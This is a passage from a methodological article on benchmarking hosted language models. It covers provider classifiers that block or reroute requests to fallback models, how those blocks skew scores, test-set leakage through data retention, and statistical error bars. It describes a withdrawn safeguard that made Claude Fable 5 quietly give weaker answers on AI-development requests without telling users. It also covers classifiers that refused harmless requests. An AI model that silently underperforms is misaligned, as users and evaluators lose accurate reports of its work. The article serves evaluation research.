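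Providers can also make testing harder by returning less information. Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities gave stronger evidence than text. But several providers restricted related features after researchers showed that those features could reveal details of a model. In Cai and colleagues' March 2025 survey, Anthropic returned no token probabilities.

Stronger proof needs the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues suggest running models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can certify which program is running. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical watermark instead. An auditor secretly chooses a set of words for each model, and a small add-on makes the model use those words slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning. The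 auditor can then check a summary without access to the servers. However, the provider has to install the add-on, and if it produces the summary separately from the answer, it can attach a genuine summary to an answer from a cheaper model.

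## What is measured when the provider blocks or reroutes some requests?

A provider can also replace a model's answers openly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests on certain topics, such as biology and cybersecurity, and stop the main model from responding. Users then got an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or no answer. Evaluators knew about this from the start, but they still had to decide what a score for "Fable 5" should mean, and on one science test that decision changed the model's rank from second to 94th.

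### Refusals that look like answers

Anthropic handled flagged requests differently depending on the interface. According to its *System Card* (2026), the web and mobile apps passed a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and told the user. The API refused the request unless the developer had opted in to a fallback, in which a different model answers. In some other interfaces, the fallback was automatic and could not be turned off. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. Evaluators using Claude Code had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

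Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that monitoring based on error rates will not detect refusals, because the API returns them as successful responses. In a batch job, a refused request is marked "succeeded". *Fallbacks*, in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, explains that a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". Inspect has an option to raise an error instead.

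If a safety test scores refusing a harmful request as good behaviour, counting the classifier's blocks as the model's refusals raises the model's score. Refusals and blocks have the same stop reason, but Anthropic also returns a category that identifies the classifier.

A prompt's format can also trigger a refusal. One refusal category covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a scratchpad section before the answer as a common cause. Some test prompts ask for such a section, so the API could refuse a harmless arithmetic question because of the instructions around it.

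Turning on the fallback creates its own record-keeping problems. After a conversation has switched models, the API may send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns don't contain the usual marker, because no model declined them, so a script that counts markers will undercount Opus's answers, although the model name in the response is still correct. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text, whereas without streaming it starts again. Two researchers using the same prompts and the same fallback could therefore collect different mixtures of the two models' output.

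### How evaluators scored Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, counted Opus's answers to blocked questions as part of Fable's score. Fable came first on the firm's Intelligence Index with 64.9, and about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, involved a fallback to Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 9% of tasks fell back, and Fable scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus. Including those answers probably made Fable's lead look smaller, because Opus answered the blocked questions for both models' scores. A seven-point lead overall implies a lead of about 7.7 points on the questions Fable answered itself.

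Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus as a fallback, but Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Those two scores give a range for the share of science questions that the classifiers blocked. Opus's correct answers to blocked questions account for the difference of 37.6 points, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable itself answered 55.6% correctly. Fable answered at most 62.4% of the questions, so it was right on at least 89% of those it answered ($55.56/62.38$).

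Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, reports refusals on about 35% of tasks. It gives separate pass rates for tasks Fable completed without Opus (22.8%) and tasks that switched to Opus partway through (17.6%). The overall pass rate was 22.0%, but weighting the two rates by 65% and 35% gives 21.0%, so the 35% probably measures something slightly different from the share of tasks that switched.

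The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable had completed alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done at least as well on the diverted ones. Fable's lower pass rate is therefore more likely due to the switch to Opus than to harder tasks, though a five-point gap could also be chance. These scores no longer show how well the best models do, since Snorkel AI reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 of the test with 45.9%.

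Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, left out blocked tasks when it compared Fable with Opus 4.8. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, their scores differed by less than one point. Fable refused another 26 tasks that Opus finished. Those were only 2.8% of the total, but either model could have come out ahead depending on whether Fable was given a perfect score or a zero on them.

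The share of blocked tasks depends heavily on the test. Endor Labs ran Fable on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. On ProgramBench, where a model must reconstruct a compiled program, the fallback rate was 100%. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic left Fable's ProgramBench score out of the system card for this reason. In BridgeBench's July rerun, only three of 12 debugging tasks reached Fable.

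### Limits on the unblocked score

Blocked tasks are missing data. Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, given the recorded information, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If the classifiers blocked questions purely at random, a researcher could ignore the blocked ones and average the rest. But they block questions on topics in which Anthropic considers the model unusually capable, so the missing questions may be the ones where Fable's advantage over other models would have been largest.

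Researchers can often correct for blocked questions by topic. If a classifier blocked a random half of the biology questions, for example, they could count the other half double. But Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which leaves almost no answers in those topics to reweight.

With agents, a block may also depend on what the model does during the task. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median run among these had already executed four commands, and 40% of these runs had opened a file in a format used for biological data. An agent that approached the task differently might not have triggered the classifier.

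It is still possible to put limits on the missing score. Let $f$ be the fraction of tasks blocked, $s$ the fraction of all tasks that the model solved by itself, and $q$ the unknown fraction of blocked tasks that it would have solved. Its unblocked score is

$$U = s + fq$$

Since $q$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$s \le U \le s+f$$

Suppose the classifiers block 50 of model B's 500 questions and B gets 360 of the others right. Then $s$ is 72%, $f$ is 10%, and B would have scored between 72% and 82% without the blocking. Dropping the blocked questions gives $360/450$, or 80%, which is correct only if B would also have solved 80% of the blocked ones.

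We can narrow the range by assuming that the model would have done at least as well as the fallback model on the blocked tasks. The blended score then becomes the lower limit. This assumption is plausible for Fable 5, because Anthropic blocks these topics on the grounds that the model is stronger in them than Opus. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and it scored far higher than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own tests of exploit development.

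Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the limits for two tests of the next Fable model. The fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a command line. They helped with 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench, which is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large computer systems running.

| Test and model | Blocked or diverted | Solved by the model alone | Range for the unblocked score | Range if at least as good as the fallback |
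|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 79.0% | 79.0% to 87.6% | 85.0% to 87.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 37.6% to 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% to 100% | 93.2% to 100% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 74.4% | 10.7% | 10.7% to 85.1% | 22.9% to 85.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, the blocked tasks hardly affect the result. On GPQA Diamond, the result depends almost entirely on the extra assumption, and on SRE Bench even that assumption doesn't help much. The ranges account only for the missing answers, so sampling error adds further uncertainty.

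If an evaluator publishes only the blended score $b$ and the share of fallbacks $f$, readers can only place the model's own score between $b-f$ and $b+f$, because they can't tell how many of the correct answers came from the fallback model. For Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, that range is 44% to 62%. Also publishing the score with refusals counted as failures would halve the width of the range at no extra cost to the evaluator.

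### Ability and service

Vals AI's two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5 measure the service a user receives. The score is 93.18% for someone who has the fallback turned on and 55.56% for an API customer who doesn't. Neither score measures the model's ability, which is what it can do when nothing stops it from answering.

Researchers who study how fast AI is progressing need to measure ability. If they read the 55.56% as a measure of scientific knowledge, they would conclude that Fable 5 was far behind older models, although it was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Ability also matters for judging risk, because someone may get past the classifiers, and because approved organisations can use Mythos 5 without some of them. Anthropic can also loosen a classifier without retraining the model, so a low score today may be a poor guide to what users can get from the same weights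 next month.

A measure of the service is more useful to customers than a measure of the model. A biologist who chose Fable in June 2026 would have received Opus's answers to most questions, and Fable's ability in biology would not have affected those answers. A blended score suits customers if they will use the same fallback. It also has to cover their own field, since a drop of 0.2 points on a general index can coincide with a drop of 38 points in science.

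*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This is nearly true for biology and cybersecurity but too strong for other subjects. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic describes Fable's performance in those sessions as effectively the same as Mythos 5's. The article also notes that the public can't use the version without classifiers and that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. These are good reasons to publish a dated service score, but they don't make ability less worth measuring. The article adds that nobody could evaluate Mythos 5 independently. Most evaluators had no access to it, but the system card describes external tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR.

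### The hidden safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that evaluators could not have handled in any of these ways. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which described measures against requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively, without telling the user, rather than refuse them or pass them to Opus. The possible methods included changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, and using steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity while it runs.

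Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, a typical 500-question test would contain 0.15 affected questions on average. But a test of AI research skills could contain far more, because most of its tasks might fall within the safeguard's scope.

When refusals are visible, the researcher can at least see which answers are missing. With a hidden safeguard, $f$ is unknown and the weakened answers count as genuine, so the researcher can't calculate the range from $s$ to $s+f$. Suppose a test has 100 AI engineering tasks and the safeguard lowers the success rate on 30 of them from 60% to 40%. The score falls by six points, and the researcher has no reason to suspect that the model is better than its score. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the safeguard would probably affect the same tasks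 each time.

Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that the 0.03% figure shows how often the safeguard fires but not how often it fires on the wrong person, and that outsiders had no way to check either number. That criticism is fair, because a company can verify a refusal rate from its own bills and logs but can't count answers that are merely worse.

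Anthropic reversed the policy within days, announcing on 11 June that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card the same day. WinBuzzer quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong trade-off". WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), but the system card had listed distillation among the topics with visible safeguards. Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards might be easier to get around and might flag more harmless requests. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI development in its first few days should rerun those tests, because there is no record of which answers the safeguard affected.

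### Anthropic's reasons and later changes

Anthropic argues that it blocked so much because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Vaccine research, for instance, may involve growing a dangerous pathogen. The company feared that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon or attack computer systems. It also said that the model's help with AI development might speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic deliberately released the model with broad classifiers because refining them first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. That decision may have been reasonable, but it made scores from June depend on filters that Anthropic already planned to change.

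The first major change made the filters stricter. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, then released it again with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own tests. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that require finding faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that require connecting pieces of software, the score fell by only two points. On a separate test of professional work, the number of tasks Fable solved fell from 246 to 243 out of 480.

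Mercor blames the new classifier for the decline. The pattern fits this explanation, since the classifier flags harmless debugging requests and a general decline should have affected the other tasks too. But Mercor doesn't report the number of diverted tasks, which would have tested the explanation directly.

In August, Anthropic made Fable 5's biology filter less strict. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and classroom biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still fell back, by then to Opus 5. A researcher who repeated a science test after the update could therefore have got a higher score even if Fable 5's weights hadn't changed, because the filter blocked fewer questions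 and a newer model may have answered those it still blocked. The 85% figure doesn't show how much results on a test like GPQA Diamond would change, because its questions are more specialised than most users' questions.

Fable 5.1, released in September, flagged fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Fallbacks also affected scores on nontechnical subjects. In Vals AI's results, counting tasks with a fallback as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on a legal research test from 55.29% to 54.33%.

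Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has the same refusal categories as Fable 5.1. The API still refuses flagged requests unless the developer sets up a fallback, and the permitted fallback models are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. According to Anthropic, the fallback model doesn't receive Fable 5.2's earlier reasoning, so an agent that switches mid-task loses some of its work as well as the stronger model. The API never retries a request that a classifier has refused for trying to extract the model's reasoning.

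Anthropic has since added similar classifiers to several cheaper models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers in Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document retrieved during a test can trigger a block even if the question is harmless. Anthropic is also starting to consider signals of how trustworthy a customer's account is, so two laboratories that send the same questions might have different ones blocked.

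Comparisons are harder when both models have classifiers. If each model could have solved all or none of its own blocked questions, the gap between their unblocked scores satisfies

$$s_A - s_B - f_B \;\le\; U_A - U_B \;\le\; s_A - s_B + f_A$$

Suppose model A leads model B by two percentage points on a 500-question test with refusals counted as failures, and the classifiers block 5% of the questions for each model. Without the classifiers, A could be anywhere from three points behind to seven points ahead. If they block the same 25 questions for both models, the researcher can at least compare the two fairly on the other 475.

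## What can platform documentation guarantee?

Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers twice in the summer of 2026 without changing the model's name. This didn't break its promise to keep the weights fixed for each model ID, because the classifiers are separate software. Before citing a provider's documentation, a researcher has to check how firm the promise is and whether it covers the possible source of error.

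### How firm the wording is

Contract terms are the strongest kind of statement, because the customer has a remedy if the provider breaks them. Anthropic signs a separate agreement with customers who handle health records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls that agreement the "official source of truth" for which features it covers, so the contract takes precedence over the web page.

Most documentation only describes how a service is supposed to work. For example, Anthropic states that an undated model name "maps to a single, fixed model snapshot". This is good evidence of what the company intends, but engineers make mistakes, and the company can rewrite the page.

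Providers commit to less when they use best-effort language. On the same retention page, Anthropic promises to delete stored data on the "shortest practical" schedule, which sets no deadline. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only to try to return the same output for the same seed.

Anthropic lists parts of its serving software that can change under a fixed model ID, but the list doesn't include the dates of past changes. A researcher therefore can't use it to rule out a change during a study.

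### Five promises compared

The table compares Anthropic's own API, two cloud companies that resell Claude, and OpenAI. The dates show when each statement or practice applied.

| | Anthropic's own API | Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a named version change? | Not its weights (November 2026) | Dated snapshots are identical on all platforms (October 2025) | GPT-6 Astra's only listed snapshot has the same name as the model (2026) |
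| Is output repeatable? | Not fully, even at temperature zero (October 2026) | Same warning (October 2026) | Best effort with a seed (2023) |
| Who shares a prompt cache? | One workspace | One organisation | One organisation (2024) |
| How long does the company keep prompts? | At least 30 days for Fable models (November 2026) | At least 30 days for Fable models, otherwise on the host's terms (November 2026) | Zero retention announced for frontier models (August 2026) |
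| How long does a model stay available? | A separate schedule for each model ID (November 2026) | Anthropic's notice retiring Opus 4.1 covers only its own API (August 2026) | It has withdrawn both 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 |

### Fixed weights and changing software

Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, each undated model name belongs to one snapshot, and any update gets a new name. So claude-fable-5-2 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that these names are aliases.

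OpenAI lists gpt-6-astra as a snapshot too, so a paper can describe it as one. The undated name gives less assurance than the listing, because OpenAI sometimes adds dated versions later. ARC Prize's *Results*, a page of scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, lists GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 July 2026 and again on 30 July with that date in its name. If OpenAI did the same with Astra, researchers would need to check which version the undated name then referred to.

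Different versions of a hosted model can score differently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September, and the version dated 17 October scored 78.1%. Some of that difference could be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. A paper that reported only "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" would still leave readers unsure which score to compare its results with.

A provider can keep a promise about a model's weights even when its service is faulty. Nothing suggests, for example, that Sonnet 4's weights changed during the routing fault of August 2025. In early October, a few weeks after fixing the fault, Anthropic was still telling developers that snapshot dates let them "rely on stable performance across different environments".

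The current wording is more careful, since Anthropic now admits that the software around the weights can cause "minor differences in observable behavior". But "minor" is too vague for researchers to use as a limit. The extra classifier in the re-released Fable 5 probably lowered its score on Mercor's software engineering test by more than ten points, and a change of that size could hide or reverse a two-point gap between models A and B.

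Anthropic also advises that if a model with a stable ID starts behaving unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. That may be true once someone has established that the behaviour really changed, but a difference between two runs isn't enough to establish that. The "overnight drift", for example, turned out to be ordinary variation.

General documentation can't show what happened to a particular request. Even if a provider accurately states that 99.2% of requests reach the right server, a researcher with 500 answers can't tell from that figure which ones came from the wrong server. Identifying them requires a record of each request, and the provider usually holds the most useful part of that record.

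### Repeatability and caches

Anthropic warns that answers can vary at temperature zero, including on third-party clouds. This is strong evidence against a claim of exact repeatability, because the company has no reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The warning gives no rate, so researchers have to measure how often answers differ.

OpenAI's system fingerprint used to help developers detect backend changes. A developer could send the same request twice with the same seed and compare the fingerprints. If they differed, a backend change might explain a difference between the answers, though answers could still differ slightly because of rounding even when the fingerprints matched. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, so researchers can't count on getting it from current models. Google's recent Flash models ignore the temperature setting, so a guarantee about temperature zero would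 be useless for them.

Providers also document who can share a prompt cache. According to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, an unofficial study guide, Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, while Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI separate them only by organisation. Two research groups at the same university could therefore speed up each other's requests on Bedrock, but not through Anthropic's API if they used separate workspaces. Anthropic documented separation by organisation when Gu and colleagues ran their audit in 2024, so researchers should check the provider's current page.

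Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that the company holds cached results in memory, along with the hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) that identify them, and deletes both when the cache expires. Developers can choose a cache lifetime of five minutes or an hour. Google Cloud, which resells Claude, classes these hashes as "Service Data" rather than "Customer Data", which has different privacy terms. The hash of an evaluation question doesn't contain the question, but someone who already had the question could use the hash to check whether a customer had sent it.

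### Secret test questions

A test loses its value if models train on the questions. Suppose a later version of model B has trained on 25 of the 500 questions and now answers all 25 correctly instead of 60% of them. It gains ten correct answers, or two percentage points, without getting better at anything else.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, keeps two hidden sets of puzzles. It uses one in a competition and lets only a few trusted parties access it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this set as "theoretically free from leakage". Testing commercial models requires sending puzzles to the providers' servers, so the foundation uses a separate "semi-private" set for those tests. It requires every provider it tests to sign a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. The foundation acknowledges that these puzzles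 may still leak to a limited extent over time.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a requirement to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that month that the ARC Prize Foundation had declined to run its verified evaluation on the model, but said it would publish scores if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

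ARC Prize's results page has since listed scores for Fable 5 of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic probably granted the foundation an exception, since the foundation's policy still requires zero retention and Anthropic can authorise it. The page dates the scores 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model, so that can't be the test date. The test date would be more useful because the model's filters changed twice that summer.

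Refusing for now seems reasonable for a test that is expensive to replace, even though Anthropic promises never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. Both that promise and zero retention depend on the provider keeping its word, but zero retention also prevents some accidents. A company can't lose old prompts to a hacker, or mix them into training data by mistake, if it no longer has them.

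Even under a zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic may keep a session's text for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session. Questions about viruses or hacking are the most likely to be flagged, so Anthropic may keep the most sensitive safety tests the longest.

Researchers can also step outside the arrangement by accident:

- Batch processing, which handles many requests together without an immediate response, keeps data for 29 days.
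- Zero retention doesn't cover the playground, a web page for trying out prompts. Someone who pastes in one secret question to see how the model reacts has exposed it.
- Files uploaded through the Files API stay until the customer deletes them or they expire.
- Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, so a laboratory's second account doesn't inherit it.

The API doesn't block batch jobs or file uploads for customers with zero retention. It is safer for customers with the health-records agreement, because it returns an error if they use a feature that the agreement excludes. It also returns an error if an organisation without 30-day retention requests a Fable model. The organisation can turn on retention in one workspace and keep its secret questions in the others.

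Outsiders can't inspect a provider's disks, so they can only look for the effects of a leak. ARC Prize compares each model's scores on its public and semi-private puzzles. If the gap between them narrows over time, the semi-private set may have leaked. But the gap also narrows as models approach full marks on both sets. Ten entries on the results page score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a model with that score can do at most 1.5 points better on the public puzzles. ARC Prize also releases a new version of the test about once a year, which is a more useful defence for the strongest models.

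A researcher could also split a test at random and send only one half to providers. If a later model does much better on that half than on the other, the sent questions have probably leaked. With 250 questions in each half and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 percentage points, so a two-point advantage would go unnoticed. The check also uses up the unsent half, because testing a hosted model on those questions means sending them to its provider.

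### Whose terms apply

The platform a researcher uses to reach a model determines which company's retention terms apply. The data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, is Anthropic on its own API but Amazon on Bedrock. A researcher who uses Bedrock and cites Anthropic's promise not to train on retained data is therefore citing the wrong company's terms.

A paper that reports only "Claude on AWS" or "Claude on Google Cloud" doesn't identify which company handled the prompts. Amazon Web Services offers Claude through Bedrock, but it also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic remains the data processor. AWS's *Available models* lists the same model IDs for Claude Platform on AWS as for Anthropic's API, whereas Bedrock adds a prefix. Google Cloud also has one version of the service that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

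A gateway such as OpenRouter adds another company between the laboratory and the model provider. A laboratory's zero retention agreement with Anthropic wouldn't cover requests that OpenRouter sends under its own account, so the laboratory would need suitable terms from both the gateway and the provider.

### When a model retires

A fixed version is useful for replication only while the provider offers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in the model's name, and requests to it on Anthropic's API now return an error. If a team tested Opus 4.1 that spring and published in the autumn, readers couldn't repeat the study through that API.

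Outside researchers can apply for continued access to Opus 4.1 through an Anthropic programme. This is worth trying, but applying doesn't guarantee access, and even the original weights may run on different serving software by the time they get access.

If the original team saved a withdrawn model's answers, others can mark them again and check the statistics, but they can't test the model with a different prompt or new questions. In the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, Chen and colleagues could add composite numbers to their test of both snapshots only because OpenAI had not yet withdrawn the March version.

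### Documents change too

Providers revise their documentation, so a citation needs a date and preferably a saved copy. For example, the web address of Anthropic's migration guide for Fable 5 now leads to the guide for Fable 5.2. A reader who follows that link from a June paper will find instructions for a model that didn't exist when the researchers ran their study.

Retention periods have also changed. In July 2024, Anthropic listed a 90-day deletion period for evaluation versions of Claude, including those offered through the API. By June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* listed 30 days for API customers, with exceptions. In November, Anthropic's retention page said the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for models such as Fable. The practice may have changed between June and November, or "not retained" may allow for deletion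 within 30 days. Researchers who need to keep their test questions secret should assume the longer period unless a contract specifies a shorter one.

News reports can make a change look bigger than it was. In September 2026, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described a reversal less than three months after the launch of Fable 5. But in November, Anthropic still retained data for 30 days by default for every Fable and Mythos model. It offered some business customers zero retention for the Fable models, but only until it introduced a system for keeping the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. A researcher who relied on the headline could have sent secret questions to Fable 5.1 without realizing they would be stored for 30 days.

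### Status pages

Providers report outages on status pages, but the labels are often too broad to show what happened to the answers. On the night GitHub dealt with the misdirected Claude answers, it used the label "Incident with Copilot", which didn't indicate that fault. Anthropic logged "elevated errors" in June 2026, which may have been a complete description, but readers can't tell from the wording alone.

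Status pages can also report faults late. Anthropic first gave dates for two of the three 2025 faults on 9 September, five weeks after the earliest had begun. A researcher who found nothing on the status page in August would have been wrong to conclude that the answers were unaffected.

An entry in a provider's incident log is good evidence that something went wrong at a particular time. If 40 of model B's requests fail during a listed outage, the researcher has reason to blame the servers rather than the model. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because the provider may not have noticed the fault yet or may not consider it serious enough to list.

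### Claims that need a measurement

Documentation can support a claim about what a provider promised on a certain date. Most claims about what the service did need something more.

| Claim in a paper | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The researchers requested a model that the provider describes as a fixed snapshot | A dated citation and the saved model ID |
| The service behaved the same throughout the study | The same questions asked at the start and end, with repeats on each day |
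| Repeated requests gave nearly the same answers | The measured rate of agreement |
| Other customers didn't share the researchers' prompt cache | A test from two separate accounts |
| The provider didn't train on the questions | A contract; a comparison with unsent questions can catch only a large leak |
| No fault affected the answers | Nothing can fully support this, but checking the answers can reveal some faults |

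For the claim about training, the contract is better evidence than any test an outsider can run. For claims about the service's behaviour, a small measurement is usually better evidence than documentation, however firmly worded. But a documented warning can be enough to rule a claim out. Anthropic warns that temperature zero isn't fully deterministic, so a paper can't cite that setting as proof that its Claude results are exactly repeatable.

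## How should a study of a hosted model be designed and reported?

A researcher who wants to know whether model A is really two points better than model B should first work out how much their scores could vary by chance. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder, and a model might have answered the same questions differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. If a researcher asks $n$ questions $k$ times each and averages the results, the variance of the score is

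$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)$$

$B$ is the variance between questions, which is large if the model does much better on some questions than on others. $W$ is the average variance within a question, which is large if the model often gets the same question right in one run and wrong in the next.

### A worked example

Suppose a model always gets 250 of the 500 questions right, always gets 150 wrong and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its expected score is 60%. $B$ is the average squared distance between a question's success rate and 0.6:

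$$B = 0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.3 \times 0.6^2 + 0.2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.19$$

The variance within a question is 0.25 for the 100 uncertain questions and zero for the rest, so $W$ is 0.05. The standard error, which is the square root of the score's variance, is 2.2 percentage points with one run and 2.0 with ten, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.9.

For the price of those ten runs, the researcher could ask 5,000 different questions once each, which would cut the standard error to 0.7 points. Analysts sometimes get 0.7 by mistake because they treat ten answers to each of 500 questions as answers to 5,000 separate questions, an error Miller warns against. Treating related questions as independent is a similar error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition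 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Repeats help much more when the questions stay fixed, because $B$ then drops out. In the example, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If someone ran this model twice and labelled the runs "A" and "B", the scores would differ by two points or more about 18% of the time (16% by a normal approximation). With ten runs under each label, the average scores would almost never differ by that much.

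Two different models also differ in which questions they find hard. If $D$ is the variance between questions of the difference in their success rates, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(D + \frac{W_A + W_B}{k}\right)$$

$D$ is small when the same questions are hard for both models. The table shows the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level if both models have the $B$ and $W$ of the example.

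| Correlation between the models' success rates | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.9 | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |

To benefit from the correlation, the researcher has to subtract the two models' results question by question before calculating the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this method, called a paired comparison, to more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap typically has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeated runs, 8 points with one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both. Wang's rule of thumb for single runs is that the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of one model's score. In the example that is 2.2 points, so a two-point lead would not be significant.

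Many published rankings depend on gaps this small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the score more precise. Suppose it turned 50 of the uncertain questions into certain successes and 50 into certain failures. $W$ would fall to zero, but $B$ would rise to 0.24 and the standard error would still be 2.2 points. Every run would give 60%, so repeating the run would no longer reduce the standard error. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower temperature.

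Repeats also do nothing about errors that affect every run, such as a reasoning setting that a gateway always drops.

### Planning the study

| Step | Threat it addresses | Threats it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate the models | A change over time that affects both models looks like a gap between them | Faults at only one provider |
| Spread the runs over several days | One bad hour or day determines the result | Changes after the study ends |
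| Repeat fixed control prompts | The service changes partway through | Small changes, and faults that affect few requests |
| Fix the rules for errors and refusals | The researcher picks the rule that gives the nicer result | The answers are still missing |
| Test several settings | The result depends on one arbitrary choice | Settings that the provider ignores |
| Repeat the key result on downloadable weights | Nobody can rerun the study | The two models may behave differently |

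A study that compares two hosted models should alternate between them, because the service can change during the run. Suppose models A and B are equally good and are reached through the same gateway, but the service gets steadily worse, so that accuracy ends four points below where it began. If the researcher runs all of A's questions and then all of B's, A loses one point on average and B loses three, which creates a false two-point gap. If the script instead sends each question to A and B one after the other, in random order, both lose about two points and the gap disappears.

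Alternating runs works best for comparing two prompts on one model, because any fault then affects both prompts. If models A and B come from different companies, a fault at B's provider still lowers only B's score, but the researcher can at least see whether the gap appeared at a particular hour. In Erdem's penetration-testing study, for example, all of Claude's runs took place on one night of server overload.

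Spreading runs over several days gives a more reliable average than doing them all in one afternoon, because runs done close together are affected by the same temporary conditions. Suppose the questions are fixed, conditions shift the score randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of one point, and runs on the same day also vary with a standard deviation of one point. For the same number of requests, the average of ten runs then has a standard deviation of 1.05 points if they are all done on one day and 0.45 points if they are done on ten different days.

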